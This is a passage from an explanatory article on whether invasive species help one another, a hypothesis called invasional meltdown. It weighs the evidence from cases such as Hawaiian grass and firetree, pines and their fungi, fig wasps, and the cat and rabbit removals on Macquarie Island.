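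The gem clam's rise also falls short of a meltdown, because it involved no new species and nothing suggests that the clam helped further invaders. Grosholz warned in 2005 of a feedback loop that could speed up a meltdown, but in a 2009 presentation he reported that "We have not seen evidence of invasional meltdown in coastal systems".

### Native species as links in Australia

A native species can also pass help from one invader to another by thriving. Gribben and Wright (2006), in *Invasive seaweed enhances recruitment of a native bivalve*, examined how the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* increases the number of young clams that join a population. They considered two reasons, shelter from predators and the young clams' choice of where to settle. The clam, *Anadara trapezia*, normally lives buried in mud.

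Later work by Gribben's team found that where *Caulerpa* grows, the clams sit partly above the mud. Their exposed shells provide a hard surface, which is scarce on a muddy seabed. In the proposed chain, *Codium*, another introduced alga, grows on those shells. Both links are positive, so *Caulerpa* helps *Codium* without any native species declining. But *Codium* growing on a shell is evidence only for claim 1. To support claim 2, researchers would need to show that a shortage of hard surfaces was limiting *Codium*'s numbers.

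The case of cane toads and feral cats, which Ricciardi and Simberloff take from Doody and colleagues (2024), again follows the pattern of two harms. Toads poison yellow-spotted monitors, but it is harder to show that cats became more abundant because there were fewer of these lizards, since nobody can run repeated small-scale experiments with cats, toads and monitors. Cat numbers also rise and fall with rain and prey, and toads poison other native predators too.

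An increase in cats after the toads arrive is therefore only suggestive. Stronger evidence would come from counting cats before and after the toads' arrival, both where monitors had been common and where they had always been rare. If cats benefit from the loss of monitors, they should increase mainly where monitors had been common.

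## Molasses grass and firetree: invaders that change fire and soil

An invader can also help others by changing the physical conditions they live in. Ecologists call a species that does this an ecosystem engineer. Zebra mussels, for example, clear the water and cover the lake bed with shells. Two introduced plants also change conditions in the dry woodlands of Hawaii Volcanoes National Park. Molasses grass (*Melinis minutiflora*), from Africa, feeds fires that kill native shrubs. Firetree (*Morella faya*), from the Canary Islands, changes the soil through bacteria in its roots, which turn nitrogen gas from the air into compounds that plants can use. This is a large advantage on young volcanic soil, which has little nitrogen.

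### How grass and fire sustain each other

These woodlands once had an open canopy of native ʻōhiʻa trees over dense shrubs, with only sparse sedges and lichens between them. In the 1960s and 1970s, introduced beardgrass and broomsedge filled the gaps. *Ecosystem vs. community recovery 25 years after grass invasions and fire* (D'Antonio, Yelenik and Mack, 2017) describes sites on the volcano Kīlauea that burned in 1970 and again in 1987, in fires fueled by introduced grasses. Molasses grass then spread over the burned ground in a thick mat and kept native trees and shrubs from growing back.

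Ecologists call this the grass-fire cycle. Grass carries fire across ground where it might once have gone out, the fire kills woody plants that recover slowly, and the grass quickly regrows and fuels the next fire. Other grasses fueled the first fires here, and molasses grass took over afterward.

Carla D'Antonio, an ecologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has studied these woodlands since 1990. In a talk reported in Environment Hawai`i's *Climate Change Forces New Understanding of Plant Invasions in Hawai`i Ecosystems* (2014), she said that fires had become four times as frequent and much larger after beardgrass invaded. The rise in frequency could be partly due to people starting more fires. The increase in size is better evidence that the grass is responsible, because a fire's size depends more on how easily it spreads.

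Either figure is harder to compare with what was natural. Smith and Tunison (1992) point out in *Fire and Alien Plants* that there are few accounts of natural fires in Hawaii, and that the trees lack the annual growth rings needed to date fire scars precisely.

In the park's eastern coastal lowlands, fire barely reduced the cover of native plants and often stimulated them to regrow, but in the dry woodlands higher up, almost no native species tolerated it. Seven or eight years after the 1987 fire, the burned woodland produced about 65% less new plant growth aboveground each year than unburned woodland.

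*Upward expansion of fire adapted grasses along a warming tropical elevation gradient* (2024) notes that most of Hawaii's recent fires have been at lower elevations, but warming could bring more fire to higher ground, where most of the intact native vegetation remains.

### A feedback that stopped

The fires also changed the soil. Microbes break down dead plants and release nitrogen in forms that roots can absorb, a process called nitrogen mineralization. In the 1990s, D'Antonio and other researchers found that this process was two to four times as fast where introduced grasses had taken over after fire as in native woodland. A shortage of nitrogen was limiting molasses grass, so the faster release helped it grow. This was a positive feedback, because the grass's invasion had helped cause the change in the soil.

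The feedback seems to have required both grass and fire. *Exotic grasses alter controls over soil nitrogen dynamics in a Hawaiian woodland* compared three kinds of vegetation, including unburned woodland where researchers had removed the grasses to recreate native conditions. UC Santa Barbara's *Ecosystem processes*, a summary of this research, says the grasses had little or no effect on nitrogen where the woodland hadn't burned. Nitrogen cycling sped up only after fire had killed the native plants.

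Stephanie Yelenik and D'Antonio later returned to the same marked sites, found molasses grass dying back, and repeated the measurements. They published the results in *Nature* in 2013. Mineralization in the grassland had fallen by half in 17 years and was back to its level before the invasion (Cohen 2013, *Impacts of Plant Invasions Lessen Over Time*).

A difference in rainfall probably doesn't explain the drop, although they had measured mineralization only in two short periods. Rainfall was similar in both periods, and soil kept at constant moisture in the laboratory showed the same pattern. An earlier talk on the work, *Long-term ecosystem impacts of invasions and implications for community dynamics* (Yelenik, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2012), also reported that mineralization in native woodland hadn't changed over the 17 years, so a change affecting the whole area is unlikely to have caused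 the drop.

They proposed that rain had washed nitrogen out of the soil. Plants in the burned grassland grew slowly and took up little nitrogen in winter, when rain was plentiful and microbes were releasing a lot of nitrogen. You would expect mineralization to fall if this had happened, but the fall doesn't show where the nitrogen went.

The team also studied unburned woodland that molasses grass had recently invaded. At the start of the rainy season, soil microbes there took up more nitrogen than they released, the opposite of what researchers had found after the fires.

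### Firetree moves in

Native plants didn't return as the feedback weakened. To find out why, Yelenik and D'Antonio planted seedlings of seven native and introduced woody species among the grass. They added nitrogen fertilizer to mimic the early years of the invasion and reduced competition from the grass to mimic the later years, when it was dying back.

Five of the species grew and survived better with either treatment. For them, late conditions offered more room but less nitrogen than early conditions. The other two, firetree and the native koa, did much better in the late conditions. Both fix nitrogen, so they depend less on nitrogen from the soil.

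Firetree did best because it grows faster than koa. Birds also spread its seeds, and Yelenik said it was moving into the sites "at a frightening rate". Koa is sparse in the area and spreads slowly, so it wasn't arriving on its own.

In 2017, D'Antonio and colleagues described the burned sites as still covered in molasses grass, with scattered firetrees that were becoming more common. They credited firetree with raising annual plant growth and the amount of stored nitrogen to the levels found in unburned woodland. But the plants still held much less carbon, and native woodland wasn't returning. They expected a lasting savanna of introduced grass and firetree.

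Living grass hinders firetree seedlings, which did better with less of it around them. The grass may have helped firetree earlier by fueling fires that killed the native trees and shrubs. However, firetree also increased in woodland that hadn't burned, so it didn't need fire to invade. Researchers could measure how much fire helped by sowing equal numbers of firetree seeds in burned and unburned woodland and counting the young trees.

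Beardgrass hindered other invaders too. *The response of native species to removal of invasive exotic grasses* describes an experiment begun in 1991, in which D'Antonio, Hughes and colleagues cleared introduced grasses from plots 20 meters square and kept them clear for three years. Two fast-growing native shrubs grew more there than in plots with grass. But according to Environment Hawai`i, many young molasses grass and firetree plants also came up in the cleared plots. Ecologists call it invasional interference when one invader holds back another.

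D'Antonio expected beardgrass to keep out molasses grass and firetree unless there was another fire. But summers became drier, and by 2012 beardgrass had declined by more than 75%. Molasses grass and firetree increased without any fire.

### Punctuated meltdown

Ricciardi and Simberloff suggest that the sequence from molasses grass to firetree in Hawaii may be an example of punctuated meltdown, in which invaders help each other in bursts separated by quiet periods. The feedback between grass and nitrogen stopped, and firetree then began to change the soil in a different way.

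Suppose an island gains four invaders in one decade, then five in a later decade, then six in another, with two decades of no new invaders after each burst. A biologist who counts every 30 years will record gains of four, five and six, and see a steady acceleration. Another who studies only a quiet decade will conclude that the island resists invasion. Distinguishing bursts from steady acceleration or resistance requires a long, detailed record.

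But a record with fast and slow periods doesn't prove the hypothesis. Bursts of shipping could produce the same pattern, and a theory that allows both acceleration and pauses can fit almost any history. A stronger test would be to predict which disturbance or invader will end a quiet period, then check whether the species that follow depend on it.

Ricciardi and Simberloff also distinguish punctuated meltdown from serial replacement, in which a newcomer harms an established invader and largely or wholly replaces it, and their combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects. Molasses grass and firetree don't fit serial replacement neatly, because both persist in the burned woodland. They don't clearly fit meltdown either, because the early feedback mainly helped the grass, and the tree may have benefited more from the grass's decline than from any help the grass provided.

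### Which invaders does firetree help?

For firetree to start another burst, it must help other invaders. Ricciardi and Simberloff describe three possible cases:

- **Earthworms:** Firetree's nitrogen-rich leaf litter increased the abundance of introduced earthworms. Nobody has investigated whether the worms then helped firetree take over from molasses grass.
- **Leafhoppers:** The two-spotted leafhopper, an introduced insect that feeds on plants, became more abundant locally with firetree.
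- **Other plants:** Nitrogen left in the soil after firetrees die may help other introduced plants invade, much as the soil left behind by introduced pines can after people cut them down. Ricciardi and Simberloff say only that this "may have" happened.

The first two are evidence for claim 2, that one invader increases another's population, at least locally. An increase near firetrees may not mean an increase across the island, because insects can gather on a favored plant without becoming more numerous overall. The help to other plants is plausible but less certain. None of the three involves a species that needed firetree to establish in Hawaii, so they don't show that firetree has sped up the arrival of new invaders (claim 5).

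### The buckthorn web in the Midwest

The web of species around European buckthorn in the American Midwest, mentioned in the first section, has many more links. *Soybean aphid as part of a potential four-species invasional meltdown* (Heimpel, Frelich and colleagues, 2008) covered four species. Two years later, in *European buckthorn and Asian soybean aphid*, Heimpel and his colleagues extended the web to eleven Eurasian species but still called the meltdown a "possibility".

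The table covers the nine species that Ricciardi and Simberloff name. It separates what researchers have observed or tested from what they have inferred about each invasion.

| Proposed help | Observed or tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nightcrawler and buckthorn help each other | Buckthorn changes the soil and leaf litter | Each increases the other's population |
| Starling helps buckthorn | No test cited | Starlings spread enough seeds to speed up the invasion |
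| Buckthorn helps oat crown rust | The rust uses buckthorn as its spring host | More buckthorn increases the amount of rust |
| Buckthorn helps soybean aphid | The aphid spends the winter on buckthorn | Buckthorn made the aphid's rapid spread possible |
| Soybean aphid helps Asian lady beetle | The beetle eats the aphid | The aphid increased the beetle's regional population |
| Soybean aphid helps a ground beetle and a parasitic wasp | Both exploit the aphid | The aphid increased their regional populations |
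| Nightcrawler helps Asian flatworm | The flatworm eats earthworms | Earthworms helped the flatworm invade |

The link from buckthorn to the aphid is one of the stronger ones, because the aphid needs a winter host and buckthorn is the main one. Biologists first found the aphid in North America in 2000, and by 2007 it had spread to 24 states. But farmers had also planted huge areas of soybeans, which feed the aphid in summer, so the speed of its spread doesn't show how much buckthorn contributed.

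Researchers can test whether buckthorn increases the number of aphids entering soybean fields by comparing fields with different amounts of buckthorn nearby. Ohio State University describes a project, funded with $494,000 from the U.S. Department of Agriculture, on buckthorn's role as a "keystone invader" in farmland. In 2010 and 2011, researchers trapped insects across parts of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio to study buckthorn's effect on aphid numbers. If fields near more buckthorn consistently received more aphids, even after accounting for the area of soybeans, that would be much better evidence of an effect than the aphid's life cycle alone.

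A long chain also needs stronger evidence for each link than a short one. If the three links from nightcrawler to buckthorn to aphid to lady beetle each had an independent 70% chance of being real, the whole chain would have about a 34% chance of being real. The Hawaiian case involves fewer species, and researchers tested parts of it directly by removing grass, adding nitrogen and measuring the same sites years apart.

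### Beavers, muskrats and mink in southern Chile

Animals can also create habitat for each other. People brought American beavers, muskrats and mink to Tierra del Fuego for fur in the 1940s, and all three later reached Navarino Island in southern Chile. Beavers there turn fast streams and the forest beside them into ponds and meadows. For *A synergistic trio of invasive mammals?*, Crego, Jiménez and Rozzi (2016) searched 75 stretches of bank for signs of muskrats. Their percentages imply that muskrats were present on about 30 of the 54 stretches that beavers had altered, but on only one of the other 21. Muskrats were about as likely to use abandoned beaver ponds as active ones, so a dam can help them after the beavers have gone. From 202 mink droppings, the researchers estimated that muskrats made up 53% of the food by weight inland, but almost none on the coast, where mink ate mostly fish.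 Muskrats are therefore important food for inland mink, but the study doesn't show how many mink would survive without them. Crego and colleagues wrote that they would need data on the three species' population growth, spread and impact to demonstrate a meltdown. Castillo et al. (2017) nevertheless cited their study while stating as fact that muskrats help mink spread rapidly.

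## Pines and figs: plants that could not spread without introduced partners

Muskrats benefit from beaver ponds but can live without them. Other introduced species can't spread at all until a particular partner arrives. Pines in the southern hemisphere needed fungi from the north, and an Asian fig tree in Florida needed a wasp.

### Why pines failed in the south

Ectomycorrhizal fungi form a sheath around the fine root tips of trees and grow threads into the soil. The threads gather water and nutrients for the tree, which supplies the fungus with sugar in return. Hayward, Horton and colleagues (2015), in *A single ectomycorrhizal fungal species can enable a Pinus invasion*, note that a pine with no fungal partner rarely lives longer than a year or two unless people water and fertilize it.

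Almost all pines are native to the northern hemisphere. The southern hemisphere has many native ectomycorrhizal fungi, but *Tree invasions and biosecurity* reports that none of them could partner with the pines that foresters planted. Foresters had to bring in suitable fungi, often by moving whole soil or decaying litter, and few people knew which fungi the soil contained. The imported fungi enabled the plantations to grow, but in some areas they also allowed pines to spread beyond them.

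Researchers have used Isla Victoria, a 20-kilometer-long island in a national park in Argentina, to test how much the fungi matter. Between 1910 and the late 1930s, people planted about 135 introduced tree species there, many from the pine family. Only a few have become invasive, and they are dense only near the plantations.

Nuñez, Horton and Simberloff (2008), in *Lack of mutualisms as barrier for Pinaceae invasion*, tested whether missing fungi could explain this. They grew seedlings in a greenhouse in soil from far away from the plantations, and the seedlings given fungi grew three times as much as those without. They also grew seedlings without added fungi in soil from near the plantations. Four times as many seedlings picked up fungi there as in the soil from far away, and they picked up five times as many fungal species. Seedlings in the field also established and grew better near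 the plantations.

The comparison of near and far soil is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because soil near a plantation may differ in more than its fungi. The first experiment avoided that problem by adding fungi to half of the same soil. But its seedlings grew in a greenhouse, without deer, drought or competition from native trees. It therefore shows that a lack of fungi limits growth, but not that this is the main thing limiting the invasion.

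Seeds may also fail to travel far enough. *How are monospecific stands of invasive trees formed?* describes an invasion by Douglas-fir, a member of the pine family, that thinned out abruptly at around 100 meters. A shortage of seeds could explain part of this, but seed numbers usually fall gradually with distance, so a shortage doesn't explain the sharp edge well.

A new tree needs a seed and a spore in the same place, and the two travel separately. Suppose 1,000 seeds land some distance from a plantation, where 2% of the ground holds suitable spores. Only about 20 seeds land on ground with spores. If spores spread to 20% of the ground, that number rises to about 200, even though no more seeds have arrived. But once spores are everywhere, all 1,000 seeds have the partner they need, and additional spores make no difference.

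### Fungi in boar and deer dung

Introduced mammals may be spreading the spores on Isla Victoria. Red deer and fallow deer arrived at about the same time as the trees, and wild boar invaded in 1999. Boar dig up and eat fungi that fruit underground.

For *Exotic Mammals Disperse Exotic Fungi That Promote Invasion by Exotic Trees* (2013), Nuñez, Hayward and colleagues collected fresh dung in native forest within 200 meters of the plantations. They sanded off the outer millimeter of the dung, in case spores had landed on it later, then ground up the rest and added it to pots of sterilized soil. They planted ponderosa pine in half of the pots and Douglas-fir in the other half, with 40 pots for each combination of tree and dung. Another 40 pots received sterilized dung.

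After nine months, about 35% of the seedlings grown with boar dung had ectomycorrhizal fungi on their roots, compared with 16% of those grown with deer dung and none of those grown with sterilized dung. The team identified seven species of fungus, all introduced. Most of the fungi belonged to *Rhizopogon*, a genus that fruits underground and partners almost exclusively with trees in the pine family. The smell of the fruiting bodies attracts mammals, which eat them and pass the spores in their dung.

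Native mammals probably contribute little near the plantations. The team set 100 traps there for nine days in total and caught one mouse. In a mainland forest a kilometer from the island, the same method caught about 27 mice a day. The native dwarf deer now lives only in the north of the island, away from the study area.

This is good evidence that boar and deer carry living spores of introduced fungi, and that the spores can colonize introduced trees. It links three groups of invaders (claim 4 from the first section). But the team didn't test how many spores the wind carries. All the dung also came from near plantations, so they didn't show that the animals were taking fungi to places that lacked them. The deer lived alongside the plantations for most of a century without the trees spreading far, so deer carrying spores can't have been enough to start a wider invasion.

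Boar may do more to spread introduced fungi, since they can travel 1 to 12 kilometers in a day. If they do, the fungi should have become more common far from the plantations since 1999, and young trees should have followed. Fencing boar out of some of those areas would help separate their effect from the wind's.

### One fungus may be enough

A northern forest can contain several hundred species of ectomycorrhizal fungus. Hayward and colleagues studied lodgepole pines spreading from a plantation near Coyhaique, in Chilean Patagonia, to find out how few of these species pines need to invade. Foresters had planted the site around 1981, apparently without deliberately adding fungi. The team dug up root tips from 104 trees, inside the plantation and along two lines leading away from it, and obtained fungal DNA from 71 of them.

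They found only four species of fungus. One of these, *Suillus luteus*, was on every tree sampled outside the plantation except the five closest to it. Beyond 250 meters, the team detected no other fungus on the vast majority of trees. *Suillus* produces many long-lived spores, which animals and wind carry over long distances, and it colonizes pine roots quickly.

The team concluded that a single fungus can be enough for a pine invasion, though they showed only that it is enough for young pines to establish. They thought the distant trees might also survive to reproduce without other fungi, but they sampled each tree only once.

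If one fungus is enough, introducing it removes most of the barrier, and a second or third fungal species may add little. The fungus would then act like the single helper in the first section's toy model, which raises the success of later arrivals once but doesn't keep raising it.

The fungi may still help other invaders. In *Belowground legacies of Pinus contorta invasion and removal*, Dickie, St John and colleagues (2013) found that lodgepole pines in New Zealand, and their removal, increased ectomycorrhizal fungi and the supply of nutrients in the soil. After the pines were cut down, Douglas-fir, another invader, established more easily, and introduced grasses grew more.

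### A fig tree without its wasp

*Ficus microcarpa* is a fig tree native to the region from India and southern China to northern Australia, and a popular street tree elsewhere. Its flowers line the inside of the fig, where wind and most insects can't reach them. A tiny wasp, *Eupristina verticillata*, crawls in with pollen from another fig and lays eggs in some of the flowers. The tree can't set seed without this wasp, which can breed only in the tree's figs.

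In Florida, people could plant the fig tree, but it couldn't spread by seed until its pollinating wasp arrived. Ricciardi and Simberloff cite this as an example of an established species later joined by a partner from its native range. The tree has since become established in many other warm places, including Hawaii, Brazil and the Mediterranean. *Insect responses to host plant provision beyond natural boundaries* attributes this to the tree's popularity and the widespread introduction of its pollinators.

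*Pollination of Ficus elastica* describes a related species, the India rubber tree, which began to reproduce again in Singapore once its pollinating wasp was present. The researchers also inspected dozens of the trees in towns in Peninsular Malaysia, Thailand and southern China, and found figs but none that wasps had pollinated.

*Ficus microcarpa* and its wasp are strong evidence for claim 3, that help can be mutual, because neither can reproduce without the other. As with the malaria parasite and its mosquito, the dependence follows from the life cycle, so we can't generalize to most plants, which have less specialized pollinators.

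In a new country, this fig needs one particular wasp to make seeds, but many local birds can spread them. More than 200 vertebrate species, mostly birds, eat its fruit, according to *Phenology and pollinating wasp dynamics of Ficus microcarpa L.f*.

### Plants that find new partners

Many plants need fungi but can use local ones. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow inside roots instead of forming a sheath around them, occur worldwide and can partner with many kinds of plants. *Tree invasions and biosecurity* considers it highly likely that introduced plants find new partners among them.

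Introduced acacias need bacteria in their roots to fix nitrogen. *The spread of non‐native species*, a review, reports that the bacteria often invade alongside the acacias, or the acacias pick them up from the local soil. Introduced and native bacteria can also exchange genes. Ricciardi and Simberloff describe hybrids that can live in soils where the introduced strains can't, so the plants that depend on them can spread further.

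Blue gum, an Australian eucalyptus, partners with both introduced fungi and fungi that are new to it. *Context dependency, co-introductions, novel mutualisms, and host shifts* reports that its roots had more fungi, and more kinds of fungi, in native oak forest than in plantations or shrubland. But its seedlings have more trouble establishing there, perhaps because of shade or leaf litter, so having plenty of fungal partners is not always enough for a plant to invade.

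Strict dependence on a partner seems to be the exception in the few systems where ecologists have compared it with help that merely improves an invader's odds. Ricciardi and Simberloff say the second kind is more common in some ecosystems, but their examples, the Great Lakes and the Ponto-Caspian species, are all aquatic and don't provide a figure for land plants. Famous cases like pines and figs are a poor guide to how common strict dependence is, because they are likely to attract attention for being so completely dependent.

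### An ant that spreads seeds

Introduced species that help each other can change which plants grow in a place, even when none of them strictly needs the help. Some plants have seeds with a fatty attachment that ants eat. The ants carry the seeds away and discard them, often where the seedlings don't have to compete with the parent plant.

*Mutualism between co-introduced species facilitates invasion and alters plant community structure* (Prior, Robinson and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with the European ant *Myrmica rubra*, which has invaded North America. The researchers set up mesocosms, which are small, controlled experimental communities, with invasive and native plants whose seeds ants disperse. Some had *Myrmica*, and others had a native ant, *Aphaenogaster rudis*. The researchers then measured how many seeds the ants moved and which seedlings came up.

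*Myrmica* dispersed seeds better than the native ant did, both in the mesocosms and in separate laboratory and field trials. The invasive plant dominated where *Myrmica* was present, and native plants dominated where the native ant was. Because the team chose which ants went where, differences between sites can't explain the result, as they might in a survey.

The team found that the changes came from traits of the ants and plants, including how well each ant dispersed seeds, not from the invasive ant favoring a plant it evolved with. An equally good disperser from another continent might have had the same effect.

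The two ants can meet in real forests. *Interactions between seed-dispersing ant species affect plant community composition in field mesocosms* (2020) put them together with four plant species. *Myrmica* found and moved seeds more effectively, but the native ant was more aggressive. When both ants were present, the mix of seedlings was closer to that grown with the native ant alone. The native ant may therefore limit the invader's effect on plants where both ants live, which is a form of biotic resistance.

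Both experiments measured seedlings. To establish claim 2, that the ant raises the invasive plant's population, researchers would also need to follow the plants until they reproduced.

### Do species with a shared past help each other more?

Ricciardi and Simberloff's hypothesis of coevolved species assembly assumes that species which evolved together should harm each other less and form more mutualisms. If people bring several of these species to the same new place, the species may quickly rebuild relationships from their native range. Each new arrival then finds more potential partners, prey or hosts, and the rate of invasion rises.

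The parasitic flatworm *Bucephalus polymorphus*, from the Black and Caspian Sea region, lives first in zebra mussels, then in fish of the carp family, and becomes an adult in the pike-perch. After both the mussel and the pike-perch had invaded new parts of Europe, the parasite could complete its life cycle there. It spread to inland lakes and killed large numbers of carp-family fish.

Ricciardi and Simberloff also cite simulations from *14 Questions for Invasion in Ecological Networks* (Pantel and colleagues, 2017). Invasion success in these simulations rose more steeply with the number of introductions when the species shared a history elsewhere. This would be like a larger c in the first section's toy model, where c is the amount by which each established species raises the next one's chance. The simulations support the logic of the hypothesis, but only field data can show how often real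 invaders behave this way.

The field evidence is mixed. A review by Braga and colleagues (2018) found weaker support for meltdown in studies of coevolved invaders than in those of invaders with no shared past. Some strong partnerships also form between species that did not evolve together. On citrus trees in California, for example, the Argentine ant, from South America, protects the red scale, an Asian insect, from predators, and the scale becomes more abundant.

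Species that evolved together can also be enemies. Introduced plants often benefit at first from leaving behind the insects that eat them, but this advantage shrinks 50 to 200 years after they invade. When those insects arrive, the plants provide them with food and are harmed as a result. This increases the number of invaders but may reduce the damage done by some of the earlier ones.

### Insects that follow their plants

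Most plant-eating insects can use only certain hosts. Bertelsmeier, Bonnamour and colleagues (2024), in *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions*, argue that introduced plants may be a "necessary precondition" for many insect invasions. The insects in turn provide food for introduced predators and parasites. Their examples include several chains of three invaders:

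| Plant | Insect that feeds on it | Next invader | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eucalyptus | A sap-sucking psyllid | A parasitic wasp | The wasp appeared in Portugal in 2011, four years after the psyllid |
| Bermuda grass | A mealybug that makes honeydew | The red imported fire ant | Each is more abundant where the one before it is |
| Tree of heaven | The brown marmorated stink bug | A parasitic wasp | The wasp reached North America by accident while officials were considering its release |

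The stink bug prefers tree of heaven but eats many other plants, so it probably doesn't need the tree. The claim that an insect needs an introduced plant to spread is much stronger for specialists. At least 43 insect species that feed on eucalyptus have invaded other continents, and they could hardly have done so before people planted eucalyptus there.

Bertelsmeier and colleagues rely on two earlier analyses for the global pattern. Liebhold and colleagues compared 44 areas, from small islands to whole continents, and found that the number of plant species, native and introduced, best predicted the number of introduced insects. Bonnamour and colleagues found that plant invasions before 1900 predicted recent insect invasions better than more recent plant invasions did. They also found that the movement of invasive plants between regions explained the movement of insects much better than trade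 did.

The century-long lag is consistent with plants spreading first and insects following, but part of it may be a delay in discovering the insects. Bertelsmeier and colleagues cite an estimated median of about 80 years between the establishment and discovery of one large group, the true bugs, in the United States. Some recently discovered insects may therefore have arrived long ago, perhaps on the plants they eat.

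Introduced insects have historically arrived mainly through trade in live plants, so the plants and insects would tend to come from the same regions even if the plants did not help the insects after arrival. Ricciardi and Simberloff make a similar point about groups of invaders with a shared history, including the Ponto-Caspian species in the Great Lakes. They attribute the arrival of those species largely to shipping and the species' own traits.

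Most known cases of invaders helping each other could involve species from the same region by chance alone. If 90 of a country's 100 introduced species come from one region and 10 from another, about 82% of all possible pairs share a region of origin. If invaders helped each other at random, about 82% of the helpful pairs would too. To support the hypothesis, researchers need to show that species from the same region help each other at a higher rate than species from different regions.

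Bertelsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested whether a particular insect needed a particular introduced plant to establish. Border inspection records could help. Inspectors detect far more insect species than ever establish, so the records include some of the arrivals that failed. Researchers could compare specialist insects that inspectors intercept equally often, some with a host plant growing in the country and some without. If the plants matter as much as Bertelsmeier and colleagues think, nearly all the insects that established should come from the group with a host plant.

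## Macquarie and Little Barrier Islands: what happens when one invader is removed

Removing an invasive species should reduce any other invader it helps. If Florida lost the wasp that pollinates *Ficus microcarpa*, the tree would stop spreading by seed. Killing the ants on Christmas Island eliminated the scale insects, as you would expect if the ants were helping them. If the removed species was instead suppressing another invader, that invader should increase, which ecologists call release.

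Release is therefore evidence of invasional interference, not of meltdown. But removing one invader tests only its effect on the other. Cats eat rabbits, so removing cats may release the rabbits. Rabbits also feed the cats, and testing how much the cats depend on them would require removing the rabbits and seeing whether cat numbers fall.

### Rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies in the Southern Ocean, 1,500 kilometers southeast of Tasmania. It is 34 kilometers long and 5 wide, with tundra-like vegetation, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*. People brought cats there around 1820 and rabbits in 1878, and ship rats and house mice also became established. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island* reports that rabbits were badly damaging the native plants by 1960.

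In 1968, managers introduced the European rabbit flea to carry the myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis. They released the virus almost every year from 1978. Rabbit numbers stayed low for about two decades, and the vegetation recovered.

Cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year in the 1970s. A program to eradicate them ran from 1985 to 2000, and rabbit numbers then rose sharply. In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) attributed the increase to the loss of the cats. They used rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images to show that the rabbits had changed the vegetation across the island. Ecologists call effects that pass down a food chain in this way a trophic cascade. The team estimated that further conservation work would cost more than AU$24 million.

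### Was it the cats or the virus?

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, agreed about the damage but disagreed about its cause. They thought four things had combined: fewer releases of the virus, plenty of food after 20 years of recovery, the loss of the cats, and warmer autumns that may have helped young rabbits survive.

The virus supply had faltered at almost the same time as the cats disappeared, with no new stock available from early 1999 to late 2000. The manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002, and rangers used it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006.

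Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Rabbits had become established on an island where cats had already lived for 60 years, and at times before 1978 they numbered as many as 150,000, with cats still present. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits a year, which was most or all of the population when numbers were low. But each breeding female produced about 19 young a season, so 2,000 females could produce almost 40,000 in that time.

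That calculation shows that rabbits can outbreed cats in a good year, but it leaves out every other cause of death. If most young rabbits die of cold, hunger or disease, cats could still determine whether the rabbit population grows or shrinks.

In their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom and colleagues pointed out that the cats' diet had changed. When rabbits arrived, cats could eat huge numbers of seabirds. By 1997 the seabirds were mostly gone and rabbits were the cats' main food, so cats may have controlled rabbits in the 1990s even though they hadn't in the 1870s.

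They also reran their statistical models with new data. Rangers had spread the virus by shooting rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it, and had recorded the number of hits each year. Using data from 1991 to 2006, and assuming that the virus had almost no effect after 2002, they estimated that losing the cats had added about 20,000 rabbits, or about 40,000 with a different set of rabbit counts. The effect of the virus was statistically significant only with the first set of counts, and they called the effect small.

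The total effect may not have been small, because the model gives the effect of a single hit and there were many. On the first set of counts, a drop of about 485 hits in a year would be associated with as large an increase in rabbits as the loss of the cats. The scale on the team's chart of yearly hits runs to 1,600. On the second set, the estimated effect of each hit was slightly larger but less certain.

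There is also very little data that could separate the two causes. The team assumed that the virus had stopped working after 2002, which left only about two years when the island had an effective virus but no cats. In all the other years without cats, there was no effective virus either.

The cats and the virus may also have increased each other's effect on the rabbits. Myxomatosis blinds rabbits while they are still active, so cats may have caught some that would otherwise have recovered. Research in dry parts of Australia found that predators can keep rabbit numbers low when rabbits are already scarce, but not once they become abundant. The virus could have kept rabbits scarce enough for the cats to control. In that case, there is no single way to divide the increase in rabbits between its causes, because the effect of losing the cats depends on whether the virus is still there.

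Cats were probably suppressing rabbits to some extent by the 1990s, and both teams accept that other factors contributed. The size of the cats' effect is much less certain. Counts in 2008 and 2009 showed rabbits declining again without cats or new virus, perhaps because they had eaten so much of their food.

Removing the cats also helped seabirds. Grey petrels were breeding on the island again by May 2000, after more than 80 years away, and other seabirds were returning from nearby rock stacks. Tasmania then targeted the rabbits, rats and mice together, and declared the island free of all three in 2014. This ended the grazing, but it also means nobody can now test on Macquarie how the cats had affected the rabbits.

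### Petrels on Little Barrier Island

In New Zealand, the species released from predation was itself a predator. Little Barrier Island, off the northern coast, is about half the size of Manhattan. Cook's petrel, a threatened seabird, nests there in burrows and lays one egg each season, according to Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats*. Pacific rats had probably lived on the island for nearly 500 years, and European settlers later brought cats. Both killed petrels, but the cats also killed rats.

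Rayner, Hauber and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial heterogeneity of mesopredator release within an oceanic island system*, compared the petrels' breeding success in three periods:

| Predators on the island | Petrel breeding success |
|---|---|
| Cats and rats | Intermediate |
| Rats only | Lowest |
| Neither | Highest |

Conservation workers had removed the cats to protect birds, but fewer petrel nests succeeded afterward. In June 2004, helicopters began spreading 55 tonnes of poisoned bait to kill the rats, and breeding success then rose.

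Ecologists call this mesopredator release. A mesopredator is a middle-ranking predator, in this case the rat, that a larger one holds in check. When the larger predator disappears, the smaller one can multiply or hunt more freely, and the prey they share may end up worse off.

The evidence comes from one island, with no similar island where the cats stayed for comparison. The food supply at sea also affects how many chicks a seabird raises, so a single change could be a coincidence, but it would take two coincidences to explain both the fall and the rise. Rayner and colleagues also found that the rats' impact varied with elevation, which a bad year at sea wouldn't easily explain.

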